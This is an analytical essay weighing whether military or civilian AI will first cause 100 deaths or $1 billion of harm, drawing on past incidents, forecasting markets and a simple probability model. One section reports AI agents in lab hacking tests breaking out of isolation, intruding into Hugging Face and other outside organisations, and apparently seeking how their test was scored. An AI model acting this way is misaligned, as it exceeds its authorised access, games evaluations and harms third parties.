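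A chat log about suicide doesn't establish that the chatbot made the user's death more likely. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users show clear signs of suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week, which would be about 1.35 million of its 900 million users, according to Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides*. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At the global average rate, about 1,500 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

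The same figures show how much harm could go unnoticed. If chatbots raised or lowered that risk by 1 per cent, they would cause or prevent nearly 800 deaths a year. Lawsuits could not reveal either effect, though they can provide sometimes damning evidence of what a chatbot told one person.

### Medicine and public benefits

No one publishes a reliable count of deaths from AI in medicine, though studies have measured how often particular tools are wrong. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They reported in 2021 that it had missed two-thirds of the 2,552 cases at their hospital, while issuing alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Doctors may have recognised many of the missed cases themselves, so the study doesn't show whether anyone died because of the program.

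Errors in public benefits are easier to count because governments have to repay the money. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared people's welfare payments with an average of their yearly income, and demanded money from people just because their pay had varied during the year. A court found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed A$1.76 billion (more than US$1.2 billion) from about 433,000 people. A later inquiry heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. But Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so it counts as AI only in a very loose sense.

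The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal involved machine learning. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and lacking Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials examined the high-scoring applications, often without knowing why the model had selected them. Tens of thousands of families wrongly had to repay large sums, the government resigned in January 2021, and compensation has run to billions of euros. The model contributed to the harm, but some of the harm began before the model was introduced, and a harsh law allowed officials to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake.

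The Dutch case is probably the largest financial harm so far in which civilian AI played a substantial part. However, it consisted of thousands of separate decisions over several years, which can't be added together and counted as one disaster. The same applies to the military AI case, the Lavender strikes in Gaza. If small events could be added together, civilian and military AI might both have passed the threshold already.

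### Large losses that don't count

Several events involving civilian technology have each cost more than $1 billion but do not meet the definition. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. One insurer estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike advertises its product as AI, but the crash came from an ordinary mismatch between a data file and the code that read it.

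Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of copyrighted books to train Claude, but the payment was for what the company's staff had done, not for an AI system's failure. Alphabet's shares lost about $100 billion in value in one day in February 2023 after its chatbot made a mistake in an advertisement, but investors' paper losses don't count, for the same reason that the flash crash of 2010 doesn't.

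### The 737 MAX

The worst recent failure of civilian automation killed 346 people in two crashes. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a new program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the plane began to climb too steeply. The program relied on one of the plane's two sensors for measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. In October 2018 that sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and the program started again a few seconds later. This happened more than twenty times before the plane hit the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 false sensor readings triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

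Each of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed more than a hundred people, and the grounding that followed cost Boeing about $20 billion. But MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, ran on fixed rules, as the Patriot missile system does, so the crashes are precedents for an AI disaster rather than examples of one.

If fixed rules counted as AI, the 737 MAX crash in 2018 would already be a civilian AI disaster, and there would be no need to forecast one. The *Vincennes*, which shot down an airliner thirty years earlier, would also count as a military case, but only on the contribution test. On the malfunction test, the 737 MAX has the better claim to be first.

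Boeing could object that MCAS did what its designers had specified and that the fault lay in the sensor, but this is only loosely comparable to Maven passing on a false database entry at Minab. The sensor was part of the same aircraft, Boeing chose to rely on only one, and MCAS moved the tail without anyone's approval. At Minab, another organisation maintained the false entry and several people approved the target.

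The case also shows that regulation does not guarantee safety in civilian industries. American regulators had certified the plane. After the first crash they estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but they let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. They accepted the kind of risk an army might accept in wartime, although regulation is supposed to hold airlines to a stricter standard.

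### When AI companies' own agents broke in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

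Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious program from one of them had run on 15 systems. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. An AI company's agents also entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. No public account appears to attribute a death, or a loss close to $1 billion, to any of these intrusions.

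These intrusions matter because nobody at these companies ordered their agents to attack outsiders. Most cyberattacks are misuse rather than accidents, because someone orders them. If an intrusion like these had shut down a hospital network, the harm would have been unintended. It would also have been civilian, since the agents were not part of any military operation. The Hugging Face attack also shows that many copies of a model can make the same bad choice together, which until recently was mainly a worry about drone swarms.

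The intrusions are weaker evidence about how much damage such an accident would do. An agent looking for a scoring program has little reason to destroy anything, and breaking into a website is far less serious than shutting down a power station. But malicious code can do great harm beyond its target. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a program called NotPetya, which spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. NotPetya involved no AI, but if an agent released a similar program by mistake, the damage could pass the financial threshold within days.

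According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa has added a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. An AI company that loses control of its agents can therefore expect to be sued.

### Wooldridge's Hindenburg

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, has given the best-known warning of a civilian AI disaster. In February 2026, he said that the rush to bring AI to market had made a Hindenburg-style disaster a real risk. The airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing in 1937, and public interest in airships never recovered. Wooldridge's examples include a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) presents his warning as a prediction that one of these will happen.

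That may be a little stronger than he intended. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) does not mention a disaster in its summary and includes his remark that the talk was not a critique of AI. He does not appear to have given a date or compared the risk with that from military AI.

The *Hindenburg* is also an awkward precedent because it killed 36 people, and an AI accident of that size would fall well short of the threshold. Four years earlier, the US Navy's airship *Akron* had crashed at sea and killed 73, but people remember the *Hindenburg*, which was filmed. A military AI disaster could likewise come first and kill more people, but be less well remembered than a civilian one.

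### Routes to a hundred deaths or a billion dollars

A faulty update would need a large fleet, and Tesla has about 1.74 million FSD subscribers, according to BGR's *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors*. If an update reached a million cars overnight and made one in 2,000 crash each day, and one crash in 20 killed someone, there would be 25 deaths a day and the total would reach 100 on the fourth day.

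Tesla would probably stop a faulty version of FSD before it killed a hundred people. When a test version began braking for no reason in October 2021, the company withdrew it within about a day. A fault could kill a hundred people before anyone reacted only if it appeared in many cars at once, perhaps because of a date-related bug like the one that affected the F-22s over the Pacific. A wave of crashes within a few hours would count as a single event, just as a swarm attacking the wrong village would.

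Hannah Neprash and two colleagues estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 patients in Medicare, the US insurance scheme for older people, over about six years. Those deaths came from many attacks, so a single attack would have to be far worse to kill a hundred people. The financial losses from one attack can still be large. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, cost its owner about $3 billion.

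Power failures are deadlier. Much of the Texas grid failed in freezing weather in February 2021, and officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm and blackouts together. AI could cause a comparable failure if a grid operator relied on it to forecast demand or control equipment, although operators have engineers on duty and usually adopt new control software slowly.

A billion dollars is a modest sum in finance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who named finance, information and national security as the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risks. In 2012 a faulty program that did not use AI lost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. But much of a trading loss becomes someone else's profit, so society may lose much less than the firm does.

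AI used in biology could cause by far the most deaths, but mostly through misuse, which doesn't count here. An accidental release of a dangerous virus would count if a laboratory caused it by following an AI system's mistaken advice. That route would have the worst outcomes, but it seems less likely than the others because biologists can check the advice before acting on it.

These routes suggest that civilian AI is more likely to reach the financial threshold before it causes 100 deaths, because shared software can stop thousands of businesses at once without killing anyone. Military AI is more likely to reach 100 deaths first, since even a severe bombing error rarely destroys a billion dollars' worth of property.

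### Many more uses, far fewer deadly ones

Civilian AI is used far more than military AI. If ChatGPT's 900 million users averaged one hour a week with it, they would use it for 900 million hours a week. Even if all of the Pentagon's roughly three million staff used AI for a full 40-hour week, their total would be 120 million hours.

Hours of use are a poor measure of danger, though, because few uses of a chatbot could kill many people. OpenAI said in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate, it would have answered about 95 billion in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about seven million for each of the roughly 13,000 targets that US forces struck. Military targeting would have been more likely than ChatGPT to cause a hundred accidental deaths in that period only if the average target was more than seven million times as likely as the average prompt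 to lead to them.

That ratio may well be true. An error about a building that a cruise missile is about to hit has a real chance of killing a hundred people, while a request for a recipe has practically none. On the contribution test, one of the 13,000 targets probably counts as a disaster, and no one has linked any of the 95 billion prompts to an accident on that scale. But one event is too few to calculate a rate from, and it happened during the most intense weeks of a war, whereas civilians use chatbots every day.

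Civilian systems that control aircraft, trains, power grids and chemical plants most resemble targeting software, in that one error can kill many people. Companies have so far given AI little direct control over these systems. If companies give it more, civilian AI will have far more chances to cause a disaster, even with the same number of users.

### What incident databases miss

Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents that could be used to compare military and civilian harm, but some entries record allegations as if they were proven. The databases depend heavily on press reports, and some use AI software to classify them. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025), for example, includes an automated explanation that classifies the event as harm that has already happened, even though it says ChatGPT "allegedly" led to deaths.

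Entries on weapons are no more reliable. OECD's *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Tested by U.S. Military* concerns the Bullfrog, a machine gun that aims itself at drones. The automated classifier labelled one version of the news story a "hazard", because nobody had been hurt, and two other versions "incidents", partly because the gun had jammed during a test. The entry as a whole is classed as an incident and lists "Physical (death)" among its types of harm, although none of the articles reported an injury.

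Journalists can't report an AI error that an army keeps secret, so the database will not contain it. Suppose a database includes half of all harmful civilian incidents but only one in twenty military ones. If it lists 100 civilian incidents and two military ones, the true numbers would be about 200 and 40. Civilian incidents would seem fifty times as common as military ones when they were five times as common.

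The databases are less likely to omit a disaster than a small accident, but they may still omit AI's part in it. Investigators can usually obtain a company's records after a robotaxi crash, and a court can order the company to produce more. But the only people who can check what the software recommended before an air strike may be the ones who ordered the strike.

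## What do forecasts and rough estimates say about which comes first?

No one appears to have published a forecast of whether military or civilian AI will cause the first disaster. Forecasters have often estimated the chance that AI will cause some kind of disaster, but whether a mistaken air strike would count depends on each question's rules.

### Forecasts of a first disaster

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and build up a public record of accuracy, has a question with almost the same thresholds as the definition of an AI disaster. The question, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, in 2021 dollars. In January 2025 the median of 135 forecasts was 75 per cent. The mean was only 64 per cent, so some forecasters must have thought such an event much less likely.

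By October 2025 the median had reached 80 per cent, according to the list of related questions beside *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). The same list showed a 40 per cent chance of a malfunction that causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage, up from 25 per cent on Metaculus in December 2024. The difference implies a 40 per cent chance that the worst malfunction before 2032 falls between the two thresholds. However, only 41 people had answered the question with the higher threshold, compared with 141 for the lower one.

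On Manifold, people bet mostly with play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* also counts an incident that causes 100 deaths. In late October 2025 the price implied a 25 per cent chance of such an incident by the end of 2026, 45 per cent by the end of 2027 and 71 per cent by the end of 2030. In July it had implied 34 per cent for 2026 and the same 71 per cent for 2030, so traders seem to expect the incident later than they did but think it just as likely by 2030. All these figures predate the war in Iran.

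### Would a mistaken strike count?

The Metaculus question counts a disaster only if an AI system caused it by behaving unexpectedly. It excludes disasters that someone ordered the system to cause and those caused by negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. This resembles the malfunction test but is stricter. An air-defence system that fired at an airliner because it falsely detected a missile could qualify, but a strike on a school would not if staff had failed to check the target. After most accidents, an investigator can find someone who should have watched the system more closely, so a literal reading of the negligence rule would exclude nearly all of them. A forecast of 80 per cent makes more sense if many forecasters ignored the rule.

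The Manifold market on AI causing $1 billion in damage or 100 deaths lists an unintended strike by AI-led military hardware as a qualifying example, provided the strike would not have happened under manual control. Its creator also wrote that if people failed to check on an AI system as their contract required, the result would still be "a clear YES", which is roughly the opposite of the Metaculus rule. The harm has to come from a single event, and each death counts as $10 million of damage. Ordinary software bugs and simple narrow-purpose models are excluded, so a program that only recognises trucks might not qualify. The Minab strike would be disputed, because AI did not control the missiles and someone would have to show that the strike depended on it. If a year has only borderline cases, the creator plans to cancel the bets on that year.

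Other rules exclude nearly all decision-support systems. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* copies a question by the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who requires AI to be the primary cause. If an engineer signs off a design from an AI system known to make mistakes, Carlini attributes any failure to the engineer. By the same reasoning, an officer who approves a target would be responsible for a bad recommendation. Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?*, which stood at 11 per cent in March 2026, excludes both advisory systems and accidents, so it counts only weapons that kill as intended. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* requires at least a million deaths and excludes incidents in which the operators knew the risks and ignored them, so it would not count deaths caused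 by an army that knowingly used a target list with a 10 per cent error rate.

A forecaster could therefore be certain that an army's targeting software will contribute to a massacre next year and still give a low probability to most of these questions. The high probabilities on these questions are better evidence about AI malfunctions in general than about military AI.

The war in Iran led to a Manifold market on who had fired the missile that hit a school in Minab. *Will the Minab school strike be attributed to an Iranian missile* (2026) stood at 7 per cent in May.

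### The nearest thing to a comparison

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and members of the public for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent.

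The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Most cyberattacks are misuse, but infrastructure errors would still rank above military systems without them. The military category includes AI-assisted systems, so a narrow definition doesn't fully explain its lower rank.

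This is some evidence that informed people expect the first disaster to be civilian. But it is not a forecast of which will come first, because an infrastructure failure could be the most likely disaster by 2050 and still come after a military one. A military disaster could come sooner because armed forces already use AI to help choose targets for heavy weapons, while few power companies let it run the grid.

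Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that the event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2031. When they answered, the strike on Minab had already killed three times as many people as the question required. Either the question covered only later events, or most respondents did not regard the strike as AI-driven. Reports that officials blamed overreliance on AI appeared in September, after they had answered.

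Multiplying the experts' 62 per cent by one in four gives roughly a 16 per cent chance of the event by 2031, far below the 80 per cent on Metaculus for a similar period. The experts' lower death threshold should have made their figure higher. The two groups may simply disagree. But the experts' financial threshold is a hundred times higher than the one on Metaculus, so the Metaculus forecasters may mostly expect accidents that cost a few billion dollars and kill few people. Such accidents are more likely to come from civilian software than from a bomb, so if that is what the forecasters expect, their forecast also leans towards a civilian disaster.

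In the Manifold market *If an AI system is responsible for the deaths of >= 5000* Americans by the end of 2027*, traders bet on which company would be most to blame. In February 2026, they gave Palantir 17 per cent and the weapons maker Anduril 10 per cent, while the chatbot makers OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google, Facebook and DeepSeek had 55 per cent between them. However, the market divides blame by company rather than by use, so a military disaster in which Claude misled targeting staff might be attributed to Anthropic. One trader favoured Palantir because of its work for American immigration authorities, which is not military. The market also counts only American deaths, although the victims of American targeting errors are usually foreign.

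Metaculus forecasters may be slow to accept that a military event has happened. In October 2025, their median forecast for when a G20 country would field fully autonomous lethal weapons was April 2031, although Russia had reportedly deployed the V2U drone that February (forecast listed on the page of another question, *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge*, Anthony, 2018). Only 17 people had answered, and they may have expected the question to require better proof than press reports.

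### What 272 experts fear most

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of their 272 experts completed all three. The experts came from 37 countries. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each of the 24 risks was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale.

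Weapons and cyberattacks tied with dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent if governments and companies took no new precautions, and at 12 per cent if they took practical, affordable ones. When the whole panel chose three top concerns each, 27 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

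This seems to give only limited support to the view that military AI is the greater danger, because the category covers anyone who deliberately uses AI to cause harm. It combines states' autonomous weapons with lone criminals who misuse a commercial chatbot, and it leaves out most accidents. The category closest to Minab is overreliance and unsafe use, which ranked eighth among the top concerns and twentieth of 24 for severity. A strike that kills 150 people is far below the catastrophic level, so these experts could expect many such strikes and still rank overreliance low.

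The Delphi panel's percentages are also hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's. The Institute's experts gave about a 16 per cent chance of any AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031, while the panel gave a 21 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from one category alone by late 2030. Part of the difference may be that only the panel counted intangible harms. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The panel's ranking of risks is probably more reliable than its percentages.

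### A model with two rates

The earlier calculation about slow procurement used constant yearly rates of disaster, m for military AI and c for civilian AI. If the two kinds are independent and neither side has a head start, the chance that the military disaster comes first is m ÷ (m + c), or 67 per cent at the same invented rates of 0.10 and 0.05. To find the chance that it comes first and within T years, we multiply by the chance that anything happens in that time:

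m ÷ (m + c) × (1 − e^(−(m + c)T))

Within five years, there is a 35 per cent chance that a military disaster comes first, an 18 per cent chance that a civilian one does, and a 47 per cent chance that neither happens. Someone can therefore think a military disaster will probably come first without thinking that one is likely soon.

The total rate used here, 0.15 disasters a year, is invented, but the forecasts offer a rough check on it. If we assume a constant rate, the October 2025 figure on Metaculus implies about 0.26 a year, and Manifold's figure for 2030 implies about 0.24. The forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implies about 0.03 for a somewhat different event. The total of 0.15 lies between these. However, none of the forecasts helps divide it between military and civilian AI, and which comes first depends only on that division.

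History doesn't help much either. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a proportion from very few cases, adds one imaginary event of each kind to the real ones. If Minab counts and no civilian event does, the chance that the next disaster is military is two in three. If Minab doesn't count either, the chance is one in two, because there are no real events to count. The two-in-three figure matches the invented rates only by coincidence. If Minab counts, the first disaster has also already happened, so the model can only predict the next one.

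### Counting only recognised disasters

Armies may conceal AI's part in a disaster or never discover it. If the public learns of AI's part in 30 per cent of military disasters and 90 per cent of civilian ones, the rate of recognised disasters is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 a year for military AI and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 a year for civilian AI. The chance that the first recognised disaster is military then falls from 67 to 40 per cent, although military disasters are still twice as common. The chances would be equal if the public recognised AI's part in 45 per cent of military disasters.

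Some forecasting questions count harm only if it is publicly attributed to AI. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* stood at 73 per cent in February 2026, with only six traders. It includes deaths from weapons, but only if an official report or a major news organisation finds that AI was a primary cause. If an army keeps its records secret, there may never be such a finding. Meanwhile, the market's creator accepts deaths that accumulate across a fleet of driverless cars, even if the cars are safer than human drivers.

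### Which inputs matter most

Each row of the table below changes the starting assumptions in one respect. All the rates are invented.

| Assumption | m | c | Military first | Military first, within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% | 35% |
| Major war throughout | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% | 71% |
| No major war | 0.02 | 0.05 | 29% | 8% |
| Malfunction test | 0.02 | 0.025 | 44% | 9% |
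| At least 100 deaths, ignoring money | 0.10 | 0.02 | 83% | 38% |
| At least 1,000 deaths, ignoring money | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 5% |
| Recognised disasters only | 0.03 | 0.045 | 40% | 13% |

War makes the largest difference because it can raise the number of strikes from almost none to hundreds a day within a week. In April 2026, Manifold's *Iran vs US (props)* gave a 17 per cent chance that the war would still be going on at the end of the year. For larger wars, the forecasting group Samotsvety published estimates by seven of its members in October 2024. They gave a 23 per cent chance that war would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years, and a 10 per cent chance that AI would. Individual estimates for AI ranged from 1 to 40 per cent. An AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. One member's high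 estimate for AI explicitly included wars fought with it, so adding the figures for war and AI would count some deaths twice.

The row for the malfunction test is based on the assumption that the system's own error is the main cause of one in five military disasters and half of civilian ones. The military share is lower because a person usually approves each target and investigators can blame that person, whereas a driverless car has no driver to blame. If armed forces hand more decisions to autonomous weapons, the two tests will give more similar results.

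The financial threshold mainly adds civilian disasters, so removing it raises the military share. A threshold of 1,000 deaths lowers that share, because a single misdirected missile will rarely kill that many people. Forecast probabilities also fall as the death threshold rises. In April 2025, the series that includes Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* gave 78 per cent for 100 deaths, 60 per cent for 1,000 and 36 per cent for 10,000. The series counts only disasters in which AI is the main cause, and excludes deaths caused by a system correctly following authorised orders. But it adds up deaths from the same glitch over several months, so a targeting fault that killed three people in each of fifty strikes would pass the 100-death threshold.

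The model can support almost any conclusion when several inputs change together. The military share is 94 per cent when counting every disaster that kills a hundred people during a major war, but 12 per cent when counting only recognised disasters in peacetime. Two people who agree on every fact about targeting software can still reach these opposite forecasts if one expects a war over Taiwan and the other expects peace.

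Uncertainty about the rates also moves the estimate towards even odds. If m is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, its average is still 0.10, but the chance that the military disaster comes first is 29 per cent in the first case and 78 per cent in the second. These average 53 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when m is fixed at 0.10.

### Where the model fails

The rates will not stay constant. If companies let AI control more power grids, aircraft and chemical plants, the civilian rate, c, will rise. If c doubled every two years from 0.05 while the military rate, m, stayed at 0.10, the chance that the military disaster came first would fall from 67 to about 37 per cent. If both rates doubled at the same pace, the chance would stay at 67 per cent, but the first disaster would come sooner. The odds therefore depend on whether AI spreads faster through dangerous civilian systems than through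 targeting.

Wars also come in bursts. Military disaster rates of 0.30 a year in war and 0.02 in peace average 0.10 if there is a major war in two years out of seven. If the next five years begin with a two-year war, there is a 46 per cent chance that a military disaster comes first in that period and a 14 per cent chance that a civilian one does. If all five years are peaceful, the figures are 8 and 21 per cent. A forecaster who used the long-run average would underestimate the chance of a military disaster coming first in the war case and overestimate it in the peaceful one.

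The last assumption, independence, fails because military and civilian users rely on the same commercial models. A faulty update to Claude could mislead a hospital and a targeting staff in the same week. Shared faults matter a lot for the number of disasters but less for their order. If they add 0.03 disasters a year and half of these happen first in military use, the military share falls only from 67 to 64 per cent.

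Sharing models could have a larger effect through failures too small to count as serious harm. When a company fixes a fault that its civilian customers found, m falls too, even without any military testing. Faults that appear only in targeting would remain.
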